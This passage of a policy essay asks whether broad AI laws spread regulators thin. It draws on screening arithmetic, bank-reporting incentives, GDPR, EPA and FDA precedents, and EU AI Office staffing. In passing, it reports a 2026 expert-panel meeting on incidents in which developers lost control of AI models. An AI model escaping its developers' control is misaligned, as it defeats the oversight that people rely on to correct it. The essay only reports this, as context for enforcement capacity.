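| Harmless systems flagged by mistake | 4.5 of 90 | 499.5 of 9,990 |
| Chance that a flagged system is dangerous | 67% | 1.8% |
| Hours to investigate all flagged systems | 270 | 10,170 |

The check is equally accurate under the narrow and broad laws, and misses one dangerous system under each. The broad law adds about 500 false alarms. If the regulator can investigate them all, it spends about 10,000 hours on them, or 16% of its year, and still finds the other nine dangerous systems. If it has time for only 100 investigations, it can investigate every flagged system under the narrow law and find all nine. Under the broad law, it has to pick 100 of about 509 flagged systems more or less at random, and finds about two dangerous ones.

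A check with a specificity of 99.9% would solve most of this, because the 9,990 harmless systems would produce only about ten false alarms. But regulators have trouble justifying careful checks on cases that are probably harmless. Black and Baldwin describe this as a fundamental difficulty, because scoring low risks precisely can use up considerable resources that the regulator was trying to save. In their view, any sorting at the lower end has to be rough, and it has to be repeated because a low-risk site may change what it does.

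Regulators can shift the sorting to companies by requiring them to report suspicious cases. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) shows how this can fail, using the rules that make banks report possible money laundering. In the model, a bank can pay to monitor a transaction, which gives it a signal of whether the transaction involves laundering, and then decides whether to file a report. The government sees the report but not the signal, and uses the report to decide how hard to investigate. It fines the bank if investigators prove laundering in a transaction the bank didn't report, but never for reporting an innocent customer.

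Suppose 10% of transactions are laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The chance of laundering is then 50% after a high signal and about 1% after a low one. If the bank reports only high signals, each report raises investigators' estimate of the chance of laundering from 10% to 50%. But the bank will also report low signals if the fine it expects for staying silent is larger than the cost of filing. If a report costs $100 to file and the government would uncover one in a hundred unreported cases of laundering, any fine above roughly $820,000 makes it worthwhile for the bank to report everything. A reported transaction then has the same 10% chance of being laundering as any other, so the report gives investigators no new information.

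In the model, the best investigative effort is proportional to the chance of laundering, so the government should work five times as hard on a selective bank's report as on an indiscriminate one's. With excessive fines, prosecutions fall to the level the government would reach without any reports, and society ends up worse off than with no fines, because banks still pay for useless monitoring and paperwork. Even if reading the reports took no staff time, they would no longer help investigators choose which cases to pursue. Takáts's remedies include lower fines and a fee for each report.

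Takáts found American data that fit the model. Banks' reports of suspicious activity grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, while fines rose steeply. Federal money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Estimates of the amount of laundering stayed roughly flat, which makes it less likely that prosecutors had fewer criminals to catch. But these are national trends over a few years, and prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases after the attacks of September 2001.

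Later research on Italy is mixed, but it suggests that more reports don't always mean worse information. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections and found that inspections led them to file more reports, and not only low-quality ones. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) examined the years from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to use their own judgement of risk. It concludes that false reports probably increased but that banks also missed less laundering, though the second result is inferred from theory, not observed. It also cites an earlier comparison of countries in which over-reporting fell in the Netherlands and rose in the United States.

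An AI law would risk the same trouble if it punished companies for failing to report but not for reporting needlessly, and left them unsure what to report. A vague, broad definition adds to that uncertainty and increases the number of companies that might report to be safe. But legislators could also create the problem in a narrow law, for example by setting enormous fines for failing to report incidents with frontier models, and they could avoid it in a broad law by requiring reports only for a small, clear category.

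### Rewards for closing easy cases

The argument about free choice also depends on the regulator trying to prevent as much harm as possible, but officials may have other incentives. Suppose that a complaint about an ordinary tool takes two hours to resolve and an investigation of a frontier developer takes 2,000. If a minister judges the agency by the number of cases it closes, its managers can report a thousand closed complaints or one closed investigation for the same effort. A broad law would give them more easy cases to close than a narrow one, so they might neglect frontier models even if no legal duty forced them to.

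A wider remit could plausibly take effort away from the most dangerous systems, but this is a guess about how AI regulators would behave. The nearest evidence in Black and Baldwin's work concerns other distortions. Divisions inside an agency sometimes "bid up" their risks to attract more resources. Some agencies label only as many risks "high" as they have the staff to handle. If firms in higher categories pay higher fees, an agency short of money has a reason to move firms up. These distortions can pull staff away from where they would prevent the most harm, and a wider remit gives an agency more divisions to compete and more firms to charge.

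Political pressure can also push effort toward the most dangerous systems. According to Black and Baldwin, resources often go to whatever is politically most sensitive, regardless of risk scores. A serious accident with a frontier model would embarrass a regulator far more than a backlog of complaints about spam filters, so officials who fear embarrassment have a reason to put frontier models first. How an agency measures its performance probably affects its priorities more than the width of its remit does. A legislature worried that easy cases will take up an agency's time could require it to report the hours it spends on frontier models.

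### How well the model fits frontier AI

The screening example assumes that dangerous systems are hard to pick out, but frontier models mostly are not. A few companies train them and usually announce them, and California requires these companies to publish a report when they release a new one. An official looking for the most capable models can start from a short list of names without screening the 9,990 harmless systems, so adding spam filters to the law does not make these models harder to find.

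The EU's AI Act lets the Commission decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, but Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that in practice the system depends on a small group of leading models that the authorities already know. He asks how the AI Office would spread its scarce resources if that stopped being true. When he wrote, in early 2025, some developers were reportedly getting less improvement from training larger models. He thought that if this continued, many more companies might reach the frontier by other methods, and that they might overwhelm the British government's AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models.

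In that future the regulator would face the labor-intensive kind of sorting. But it would be sorting through other general-purpose models of uncertain capability, which a narrow law aimed at frontier AI would probably have to cover too. Removing autocorrect and spam filters from the definition of AI would not reduce their number. Caputo suggests other ways to cope, such as monitoring similar models as a group, or tracking the main technical routes to better models instead of every company.

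The model also assumes that officers' hours are interchangeable, but an officer who checks filings for completeness may not be able to test whether an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon. Suppose that 10 of the 40 officers are specialists in frontier models and the other 30 are generalists. The generalists' 48,000 hours would cover all 20,000 hours of filings, leaving the specialists' 16,000 hours for frontier models. Narrowing the law would then free up generalists' time but add no hours of model testing, unless the regulator replaced some generalists with specialists. Caputo sees a similar advantage in adding frontier rules on top of rules for particular sectors, which lets sectoral regulators concentrate on what they know best.

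Specialisation protects frontier oversight less well when frontier cases and simpler ones need the same people. Frontier investigations need lawyers, and so do disputes over whether a simple hiring tool counts as AI. If an agency has five lawyers who work 8,000 hours a year between them, a classification dispute that takes 2,000 hours uses a quarter of their time, and a frontier case may have to wait. Senior managers can cause similar delays because they have to approve major decisions in both kinds of case. A frontier team could therefore wait months for a legal opinion even when the agency's total workload looks manageable.

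## Lessons from privacy, air pollution and medical software

Few AI laws are old enough to have a track record. The EU's high-risk duties, for example, haven't started yet. The nearest evidence comes from privacy law in Europe and from air pollution and medical software law in the United States. In each field, an agency of limited size had to apply a law with a very broad term. Such a term should weaken oversight of serious cases most when the law requires the officials who handle them to work on minor cases too.

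### Personal data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, governs almost any handling of "personal data", meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice has read the term broadly. In *Nowak* (2017) it ruled that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are both the candidate's personal data. The Court held that information relates to a person if it is linked to them by its content, purpose or effect. It also held that the consequences of classifying information as personal data, such as the candidate's right to see and correct it, were no reason to narrow the definition.

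Purtova (2018) argued in *The law of everything* that almost any information will relate to someone as sensors and software turn more of the world into data and organisations use the data to assess or influence people. Even weather data could count as personal data if someone used it to target or categorise people. The GDPR would then apply to nearly everyone processing nearly any information, and nobody could meaningfully comply with it or enforce it. She called this "system overload". She expected companies to buy certificates and checklists that give an appearance of compliance, and authorities to fall back on priority lists and shortcuts.

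Purtova supported the broad definition, although her argument sounds like the dilution claim. She thought people need some protection from any data that can affect them. She put more of the blame on how demanding the GDPR's duties are. Laws against killing and stealing apply to everyone all the time without overloading anybody, because people comply by not doing those things, whereas the GDPR requires organisations to keep assessing, documenting and checking.

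She considered three remedies: narrowing the definition, lightening duties for lower risks, and dropping the distinction between personal and other data so that all automated processing triggers at least a duty to assess its effects. She thought the third deserved careful consideration. It would widen the law further but make most of its duties lighter. Mendeloff similarly advised regulating more workplace hazards, but less strictly.

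Purtova also treated selective enforcement as a symptom of failure, because she thought that it and sham compliance would together bring the law into ridicule. That seems too pessimistic about selective enforcement, because an authority with too many cases should set priorities. She also expected the overload to come later, writing that in 2018 organisations treated much less data as personal than the definition covered. A later commentary, *Exploring the Tenability of the GDPR Becoming the ‘Law of Everything’* (2023), disputes her premise, arguing that the concept of personal data is broad but not limitless.

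Europe's data protection authorities do report being overloaded, but they attribute it to complaints and new tasks. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA (2024)) explains that the GDPR requires them to give advice, raise awareness, handle complaints, and investigate breaches both on request and on their own initiative, among other tasks. They must handle each complaint, investigating it as far as appropriate, and can refuse only those that are manifestly unfounded or excessive.

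The Austrian authority tried to use that exception against a man who had sent it 77 complaints in about 20 months. In January 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a large number of complaints doesn't by itself make them excessive. The authority has to show that the person is acting abusively, and member states have to give authorities the resources to handle the complaints they receive.

FRA's study is based on 70 interviews in 2022 and 2023 with heads and staff of the data protection authorities in all 27 EU countries, according to the conference announcement *Launch of the FRA Report on ‘Data Protection Authorities’* (2024). The National Law Review reports that a majority of the authorities said their resources were inadequate. eucrim's *GDPR in Practice*, a summary of the study, says that the authorities' tasks are growing faster than their money and staff, which undermines their ability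 to investigate on their own initiative and to supervise governments properly. They also struggle to recruit people with the right legal and technical skills.

Of the evidence in the three cases, this comes closest to the dilution claim. The law obliges an authority to handle complaints, its staff can't keep up, and the work it chooses for itself suffers. But officials who want bigger budgets have a reason to describe the situation this way. FRA did not set out to assess enforcement as a whole, and its findings don't show how many investigations authorities gave up or how serious those cases were.

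Data protection authorities have also continued to investigate on their own initiative. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counts more than 100,000 complaints a year across the EU, and more than 20,000 own-initiative investigations since the law took effect. FRA notes that the Commission's first evaluation, in 2020, found complaints, breach notifications, investigations and cross-border cases all rising. The complaints may have delayed some serious cases, but these totals can't show whether they did.

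The broad definition probably doesn't cause most of the complaints, either. People usually complain about unanswered requests to see their data, unwanted marketing and security cameras. Names, e-mail addresses and video of someone's face would be personal data under almost any definition. Excluding borderline data such as weather readings would probably remove few complaints and leave the authorities nearly as busy. They are busy because they have a duty to respond to individuals and the subject affects everyone.

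The EU has responded mainly by changing procedures. In 2023 the Commission proposed common rules for cross-border complaints, including on how authorities cooperate and what rights the parties have, to help authorities finish investigations on time. Legislators adopted a version in late 2025 that sets deadlines for these cases. The deadlines may speed up cases against large international companies, but they also mean authorities can postpone less of their work.

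### Greenhouse gases and the Clean Air Act

In the American case, officials calculated in advance how a broad term would affect them. The Clean Air Act requires two kinds of permit for "major" sources of pollution. A company needs a construction permit to build or significantly alter a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of "any air pollutant", or 100 tons for certain types of plant. It needs an operating permit to run a plant that could emit 100 tons a year. State agencies issue most of the permits.

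In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act's general definition of "air pollutant" includes greenhouse gases. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then limited greenhouse gases from cars, starting in January 2011. It believed this would automatically require both kinds of permit for buildings and plants that emitted greenhouse gases above the same thresholds.

A 100-ton threshold for sulfur dioxide picks out large plants. But burning even small amounts of fuel for heat releases that much carbon dioxide, so the permit rules would have reached apartment buildings, shops, schools and churches. The table gives EPA estimates that the Supreme Court later cited in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014).

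| | Existing permits | With greenhouse gases at the Act's thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Construction permit applications a year | About 800 | Nearly 82,000 |
| Yearly cost to agencies of construction permits | $12 million | Over $1.5 billion |
| Sources needing an operating permit | Fewer than 15,000 | About 6.1 million |
| Yearly cost to agencies of operating permits | $62 million | $21 billion |

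The newly covered sources would have paid another $147 billion in permitting costs, and decade-long delays in construction permits would have become common.

EPA explained how it reached such figures in its *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010), known as the Tailoring Rule. EPA started with the hours officials spend on each permit. An industrial construction permit took 301 hours. EPA first assumed that a construction permit for a shop or apartment building would take 60 hours and an operating permit 43. On those assumptions, operating permits alone would have required 340 million extra hours of work, or more than 200,000 officials working 1,600 hours a year.

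EPA also used a survey of 43 state and local permitting agencies. The agencies assumed a smaller, fortyfold increase in operating permits, because they counted what each source actually emitted, while the law counts what it could emit. Even so, the agencies said they would need an average of 57 more staff each. Without the extra staff, processing a permit would take almost ten years, about 20 times as long as it did then. The agencies expected to need two years to add the staff, and a quarter of the agencies were under a hiring freeze.

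EPA also addressed whether the same people would do the extra work, a question much of the AI debate leaves out. It wrote that most permitting agencies had a single unit for both kinds of permit, and that in many cases the same employees worked on both. An application from a church could therefore have delayed one from a refinery.

The estimates were uncertain. Between the proposal and the final rule, EPA doubled its estimate of yearly construction permits, from 40,496 to 81,598, after state agencies and others commented that it was too low. EPA also needed a large estimate to justify its next step. Still, the state agencies' own survey implied a tenfold rise in construction permits, enough to triple the average processing time.

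EPA responded by raising the thresholds for greenhouse gases. From July 2011, a new plant's greenhouse gases would trigger the permit requirement only if it could emit at least 100,000 tons a year, up to a thousand times the figure in the statute. EPA promised not to lower the threshold below 50,000 tons before 2016, and hoped simpler procedures would eventually let it cover smaller sources. It argued that Congress could not have intended to leave agencies "able to issue only a tiny fraction of the permits requested".

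The Supreme Court struck down EPA's changes to the permit thresholds. Congress had written the thresholds as exact numbers, and an agency short of resources "may change its own conduct, but it cannot change the law". The Court also held that EPA had created the problem by misreading the Act. Justice Scalia wrote that the general definition of "air pollutant" is "not a command to regulate, but a description of the universe of substances" that EPA may consider regulating, and the permit rules could use the same words more narrowly. He added that the excessive demands EPA's reading would place on limited government resources were reason enough to reject it.

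EPA could not have solved the problem by ignoring the churches and shops, because the Act lets private citizens sue a source that lacks a permit, even if officials decide not to enforce it. Penalties run up to $37,500 a day. Permitting agencies also had to hold a public hearing on each construction permit and decide on it within a year.

The largest polluters stayed covered, because plants that needed a construction permit anyway for other pollutants still had to control their greenhouse gases with the best available technology. The government's lawyer told the Court that these plants produced about 83% of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, while the additional large sources that EPA had wanted to reach produced 3%. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* concludes that the judgment had little effect on EPA's regulation of greenhouse gases.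 In this case a much narrower reading reduced coverage very little, because a few large sources caused most of the harm and the law already identified them.

But this example can't show that serious cases suffered, because the predicted flood of permit applications never came. A National Law Review article written more than three years after the Tailoring Rule put the number of construction permit applications at just over 300. The predicted harm also differed from the one critics of AI laws fear. A company can't start building without a construction permit, so a backlog would have stopped new plants from opening. That would have hurt the economy and perhaps kept older, dirtier plants running, but it would not have let new plants pollute unsupervised.

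### Low-risk medical software

American law defines a medical device mainly by its purpose. The term covers instruments, machines and similar articles intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the definition to software too. Read literally, it could cover both a phone app that reminds a diabetic to check her blood sugar and a program that looks for strokes in brain scans.

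The FDA never faced a workload like the one EPA projected. It had cleared about 100 medical apps in the decade before it issued guidance on mobile apps in September 2013. It announced then that it would concentrate on apps that could endanger patients if they failed, and would leave most others alone. In 2015 it took the same approach to software that only stores, transfers or displays data from medical devices. Unlike the Clean Air Act, the device law does not let private citizens sue to enforce it, so the FDA could ignore low-risk products without being overridden in court.

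Congress then wrote much of this leniency into law. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed five kinds of software from the definition of a device: administrative software such as billing programs, software that encourages a healthy lifestyle, electronic patient records, software that stores or displays data, and some software that helps doctors make decisions.

The last exclusion has the most conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information about a patient or other medical knowledge, and support a health professional's decision. The professional must be able to review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software. Congress let the FDA bring some of the excluded software back under regulation if the agency finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely.

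The FDA has since moved the boundary twice. In September 2022 it issued guidance that interpreted the exclusion for decision support narrowly, so software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation, or warned of an emergency, remained a device. In January 2026 the agency relaxed this, saying it did not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. On the same day it became more lenient toward some wellness wearables. Ten years after Congress narrowed the definition, officials are still explaining where it ends, much as the European Commission has to explain the limits of a broad one.

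Nobody seems to have published data on whether the 2016 exclusion moved FDA reviewers' time to riskier products. The Cures Act requires a report every two years on how the excluded software affects patient safety, and the first, in 2018, found more benefits than risks. That is evidence that the excluded software was mostly low-risk, but it doesn't show how reviewers spent their time.

There may have been little effect to measure, because the FDA had already been leaving most of this software alone and taking it out of the law freed few staff hours. Part of the agency's device budget also comes from fees that companies pay with their applications, so an exclusion that reduces applications also reduces the money for reviewers.

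Some of the software that escaped review was not low-risk. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested a tool that many American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among about 27,700 patients at a Michigan hospital, the tool missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Hospitals had adopted it without FDA clearance. The 2022 guidance listed detecting sepsis and raising an alarm as a device function, which suggests that officials thought the earlier boundary had let serious products escape review.

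### Too much scope or too little money

In *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement*, FRA attributes weak enforcement to underfunding and understaffing, and asks EU countries to make sure that data protection authorities have the resources they need. Defenders of broad laws can generalise from this and argue that backlogs arise because governments assign tasks without funding them.

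A backlog can't settle that argument, because it means only that there is more work than staff time. An authority with 40,000 staff hours a year for 10,000 complaints that take five hours each will fall behind by 2,000 complaints a year. Hiring about six more officers would fix this, and so would a law that generated 2,000 fewer complaints a year.

Comparing EU countries wouldn't separate the two explanations either, because all 27 apply the same definition of personal data. Their authorities' resources differ widely, so if the better-funded ones carried out more investigations of their own, that would show that money helps, but not whether the definition's scope also matters.

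A lack of money explains weak oversight better in privacy than in air pollution. Governments could plausibly cover the shortfall at data protection authorities, and FRA complains that they haven't. The Clean Air Act would have raised the yearly cost of operating permits to more than 300 times its previous level. No legislature would have paid that much to license churches, and agencies that needed two years to hire a few dozen people could not have spent the money in time. When a funding shortfall is large enough, the underlying problem is that the law covers too much.

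FRA's finding that tasks grow faster than budgets can therefore support either side, as a good reason to ask for more money or as a good reason for anyone drafting a broad law to doubt that the money will follow. Work on AI may also delay privacy investigations, because the AI Act expects data protection authorities, or bodies like them, to supervise some high-risk systems, including ones that police use. The version of FRA's summary in the Centre for Peace Studies' *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* mentions new EU laws such as the AI Act in its point about resources.

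### How closely AI regulation resembles these cases

| | Must officials act on each case? | Can they leave minor cases alone? | Do they know where the worst risks are? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy (GDPR) | Yes, on each complaint | Partly, since they decide how far to investigate | Only in part |
| Greenhouse gas permits | Yes, on each application | No, because citizens could sue | Yes, mostly plants that needed permits anyway |
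| Medical software (US) | When a company applies for clearance | Yes | Partly |
| EU AI Act | In a few situations | Mostly | Yes for frontier models, often not for other systems |

Regulators under the EU AI Act are in a position closest to the FDA's. They can usually choose which systems to examine, and the Act gives citizens nothing like the American right to sue over a missing permit. The EPA's experience would be a fair warning to a legislature that wanted to license every AI system before sale, but it applies to very little in the EU, where most systems need no approval.

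The 2014 judgment does have a practical lesson for frontier rules, which is that a regulator may be stuck with a number fixed in statute even after technology has made it absurd. The EU's legislators avoided this for general-purpose models by letting the Commission amend the 10^25 threshold. Without such a power, a regulator could have to handle far more models than the law's drafters expected, or ask legislators for a new law.

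The privacy evidence applies best to national market surveillance authorities, which receive complaints from the public, particularly where a country gives this job to its existing data protection authority. These authorities may well spend more time on complaints about ordinary tools and less on checking hiring software that nobody has complained about. They often don't know which companies' tools are harmful, so they need to investigate without waiting for complaints.

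The AI Office has less need to search for dangerous models, because the leading developers are few and well known. But it could still miss that one of them had skipped a safety test. Officials might find that out only by investigating on their own initiative, which the data protection authorities told FRA they struggle to do. An overloaded permitting agency delays new refineries, but an overloaded AI Office would leave new frontier models in use while they awaited review, because companies can release them without its approval.

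## Whether broad AI laws divide or enlarge the staff who oversee frontier models

An overloaded AI Office is an argument for a narrower law only if the Office would have had the same staff under that law. The institution-building argument is that it would not have, because a legislature that regulates AI in general has to build an agency, which later helps with frontier oversight. On this view, the agency has a budget, which a government can raise more easily than it can start a new one. Its officials learn to read technical documentation and to question companies about their tests. It opens channels for complaints. Its first cases also settle legal questions, such as how much a company must hand over, before a frontier developer's lawyers can raise them.

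The claim that broad laws dilute frontier oversight assumes that a regulator's staff is fixed. If staff numbers grow with scope, the loss can disappear. In the earlier example, where 40 officers divided their time between frontier models and hiring tools, ten more officers would have restored all the lost hours of frontier work. Broad laws can therefore avoid dilution if they bring in more staff, and if enough of those people can do frontier work or free up colleagues who can. The AI Office offers a rough test of both conditions. The British and American institutes that test frontier models, which governments set up without a broad AI statute, offer a comparison.

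### Who enforces what in the EU

Enforcement of the AI Act began in earnest on 2 August 2026. The AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and national authorities oversee most other AI systems. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order changes and impose fines.

A complaint about a French company's hiring tool goes to an authority in France. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes that member states are responsible for resourcing these national bodies. If the French authority is short of staff, that does not reduce the time the AI Office has for frontier models.

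The two levels do share some experts. In June 2026, the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists to advise both the AI Office and national authorities, with a focus on general-purpose models (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel's rules, published on EUR-Lex, let national authorities ask it for help with their own enforcement. Requests must be necessary and proportionate, and they go through the AI Office, which has to process them promptly. Most of the experts have academic jobs, according to the Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, so their time for this work is presumably limited. Many national questions about medical or hiring software could take up days that they would otherwise spend on frontier models.

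On 9 October 2026, however, the Commission called a special meeting of the panel to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of AI models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would also rely on formal alerts from these experts to learn about risky models in the year before August 2026, when the Office could not yet investigate anyone. This gives some support to the reply that broad laws build institutions that help oversee frontier models, although legislators could have attached the same panel to a law covering only general-purpose models.

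### How many people work on frontier models

In December 2024 the AI Office had about 85 staff, and only about 30 of them worked on implementing the AI Act (Voss 2024, *Getting serious about AI rules*). Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had helped negotiate the Act. By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

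Counts of the AI Office's staff in 2026 differ slightly. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told a Polish member of parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cited a Commission official's count of 145 people in six teams, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that a *New York Times* investigation published on 27 September put the safety unit at about 40.

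| Date | Whole AI Office | Staff closest to frontier models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30, on the AI Act as a whole | Voss |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | – | Transformer |
| Before August 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in the safety unit | Pisonero Hernández |
| 28 July 2026 | – | 36 in the evaluation unit | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 in the safety team | Soares |
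| September 2026 | – | About 40 in the safety unit | Uuk |

Rounding, or a few staff joining or leaving, would explain most of these differences. It seems that a little under 40 people, about a quarter of the Office's staff, worked on AI safety when its powers began.

The institution-building reply predicts this growth. The safety and compliance teams had 72 people in July 2026, compared with about 30 working on the whole Act in December 2024, although the two counts may not cover the same jobs. But hiring was slow and fell short of what supporters of the Act wanted. Voss recalls that in December 2023 the Commission promised 80 more people for the Act. A year later he asked for more than 200 in the two teams by the end of 2025.

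Voss also comes close to the dilution claim. He complained that the new posts seemed to be spread across the whole Office, including its work on international coordination and on AI for the good of society, which he thought deserved separate staff. But the Office has these tasks because the Commission wants it to promote AI as well as regulate it, so taking spam filters out of the legal definition would not have removed them.

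The AI Office's 38 additional posts were probably still only a proposal on 31 July, when AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described the office as already expanding by that number. Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed the posts, for its "new enforcement tasks", and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Her account seems more credible because it is more specific and explains what still had to happen.

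Eight AI safety think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission for a much larger increase, from 36 officials to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary of their open letter. If the Office received all 38 posts and gave them all to the safety team, the team would have 76 people, less than half the 160 requested.

### What has limited hiring

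In autumn 2025 Transformer looked into why the Office was struggling to recruit. Its advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, compared well with most jobs in Europe, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can earn millions. The Commission's rigid pay scales left little room to offer more. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Recruits had to be EU citizens, and managers felt pressure to balance nationalities, although a consultant on EU staffing thought no formal rule required it. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that few AI experts hold a European passport, and that many of those who stay in Europe prefer Paris, London or Amsterdam to Brussels.

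Senior posts were slow to fill. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but the Office still had nobody in the role the following autumn. Verdict reported the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, only around the start of enforcement in August 2026.

None of these obstacles comes from the definition of AI. A law that covered only frontier models would have met the same pay scales and citizenship rule, and it would have needed the scarcest people. A bigger budget alone doesn't remove the obstacles either, because under rigid pay scales it pays for more posts at the same salaries. So critics can't assume that spending less on minor cases would produce more model testers, and defenders can't assume that a large general budget will.

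The Act's breadth could make it harder for the AI Office to recruit, because it creates demand for technical staff in 27 countries as well as in Brussels, and they all hire from the small pool that Pal describes. If every national authority hired three people able to test AI systems, together they would employ 81, more than twice the AI Office's safety team. The Office would not lose all of those people, since some would never have moved to Brussels. Transformer's reporting suggests that the Office faces stronger competition from AI companies and the British government than from national authorities. The British government's institute hired at least two of the Office's staff in 2025.

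### The AI systems that came with the 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus put the AI Office in sole charge of developers' own chatbots and of AI systems inside very large platforms, which gives its staff a different kind of work. Overseeing a model means reading a developer's risk assessments and sometimes testing the model. Overseeing a system can mean visiting a company's offices, interviewing its employees and checking whether a product violates a ban or fails to disclose that it is a machine. The rules for requesting information also differ, according to an explanation of the new powers on the legal-news site Mondaq. For AI systems, the Office can send a simple request, which a company may ignore but must not answer misleadingly, or issue a formal decision. Requests about models fall under a separate article of the Act.

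The Commission also needs two sets of procedures. The rules for evaluating models and fining their providers took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The equivalent rules for AI systems were still a draft in November, when the institute, which campaigns for strict rules on advanced AI, commented on them. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* mostly supports the draft and asks for better protection for outsiders who give the Commission information. Reading such comments and finishing the text takes staff time that a narrower remit would not require, but the model rules came first, so the second set can't have delayed them.

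How much the new work helps or hurts frontier oversight probably depends on the product. Officials who already know a developer's model will find it easier to judge the chatbot built on it, and they may learn something about the model from the chatbot. The institution-building reply therefore looks strong for chatbots. Officials learn much less about frontier models from an advertising system on a large platform.

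A serious case about an image generator could still compete for staff. Help Net Security reports that in January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X over its Grok tool under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, after manipulated sexual images had appeared on X. From December 2026 the AI Office, which supervises systems like Grok, can take up such cases itself under the ban that the Digital Omnibus added to the AI Act. Such a case deserves attention, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk and could occupy the Office's lawyers for months.

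The platform law creates a further overlap, because the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under it. Two groups of officials now have an interest in the same product. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at Interface whose analysis Uuk summarises, thinks the laws can support each other and that the main weakness is the gap between the people applying them. She wants the platform team and the AI Office to link their risk assessments. The Office could then draw on a larger team without hiring anyone. Voss wrote in 2024 that Virkkunen had promised the platform team 200 staff by the end of 2025.

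### Complaints, whistleblowers and the first requests

When its powers began, the AI Office opened a complaint tool, a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other companies' models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The whistleblower tool may be the most useful of them for frontier oversight, because an employee might tell the Office about a skipped safety test that it would otherwise miss. The channel for downstream companies could also help, since a business that relies on a model may notice missing or wrong documentation. According to Mondaq, such a complaint doesn't decide anything by itself but can give the Office the facts to open an inquiry. These tools are a reason to have a statute enforced by an agency, but a law that covered frontier models and not spam filters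 could provide them just as well.

The Office first used its investigative powers in August 2026, when it sent requests for information to model providers. The first requests very likely went out on 24 August, the date given by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm dealt with the Office on behalf of providers. Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*, a bulletin from the law firm Fladgate, gives the same date. Mondaq gives 29 August, which is probably when the requests were announced. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that Virkkunen wrote about them on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 and 30 August.

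Mondaq describes two sets of questions. Developers of some of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models, whether outsiders evaluate them independently, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 other companies, which had not published the required summary of their training material or joined the Office's informal talks, received questions about copyright and training data. Ignoring a request or answering it misleadingly can cost a provider €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

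Most of the letters in the Office's first enforcement effort concerned something other than frontier safety, but the number of letters is a poor measure of the work involved. If each of 30 replies about copyright took an official 100 hours, the total would be 3,000 hours, or under 3% of the hours that the 72 people in the safety and compliance teams work in a year. One thorough review of a frontier developer's security could easily take longer.

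The broad definition of an "AI system" didn't cause this work either. The work came from adding a second purpose to the rules for general-purpose models, which are in a separate chapter of the Act and require providers to summarise their training data. A law limited to catastrophic risks from the largest models, like California's, would have avoided the letters. So would an EU law with the same broad definition, if legislators had left training data to copyright law.

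It is harder to tell whether the same officials handle both subjects, though the Office discusses them with companies in the same forum. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the Office's meeting on 17 July with signatories of its voluntary code for general-purpose models covered the monitoring of models after release and the information that developers owe copyright holders about their web crawlers. A shared meeting takes little staff time, but assigning both subjects to the few people who understand how companies train models would strain the Office more.

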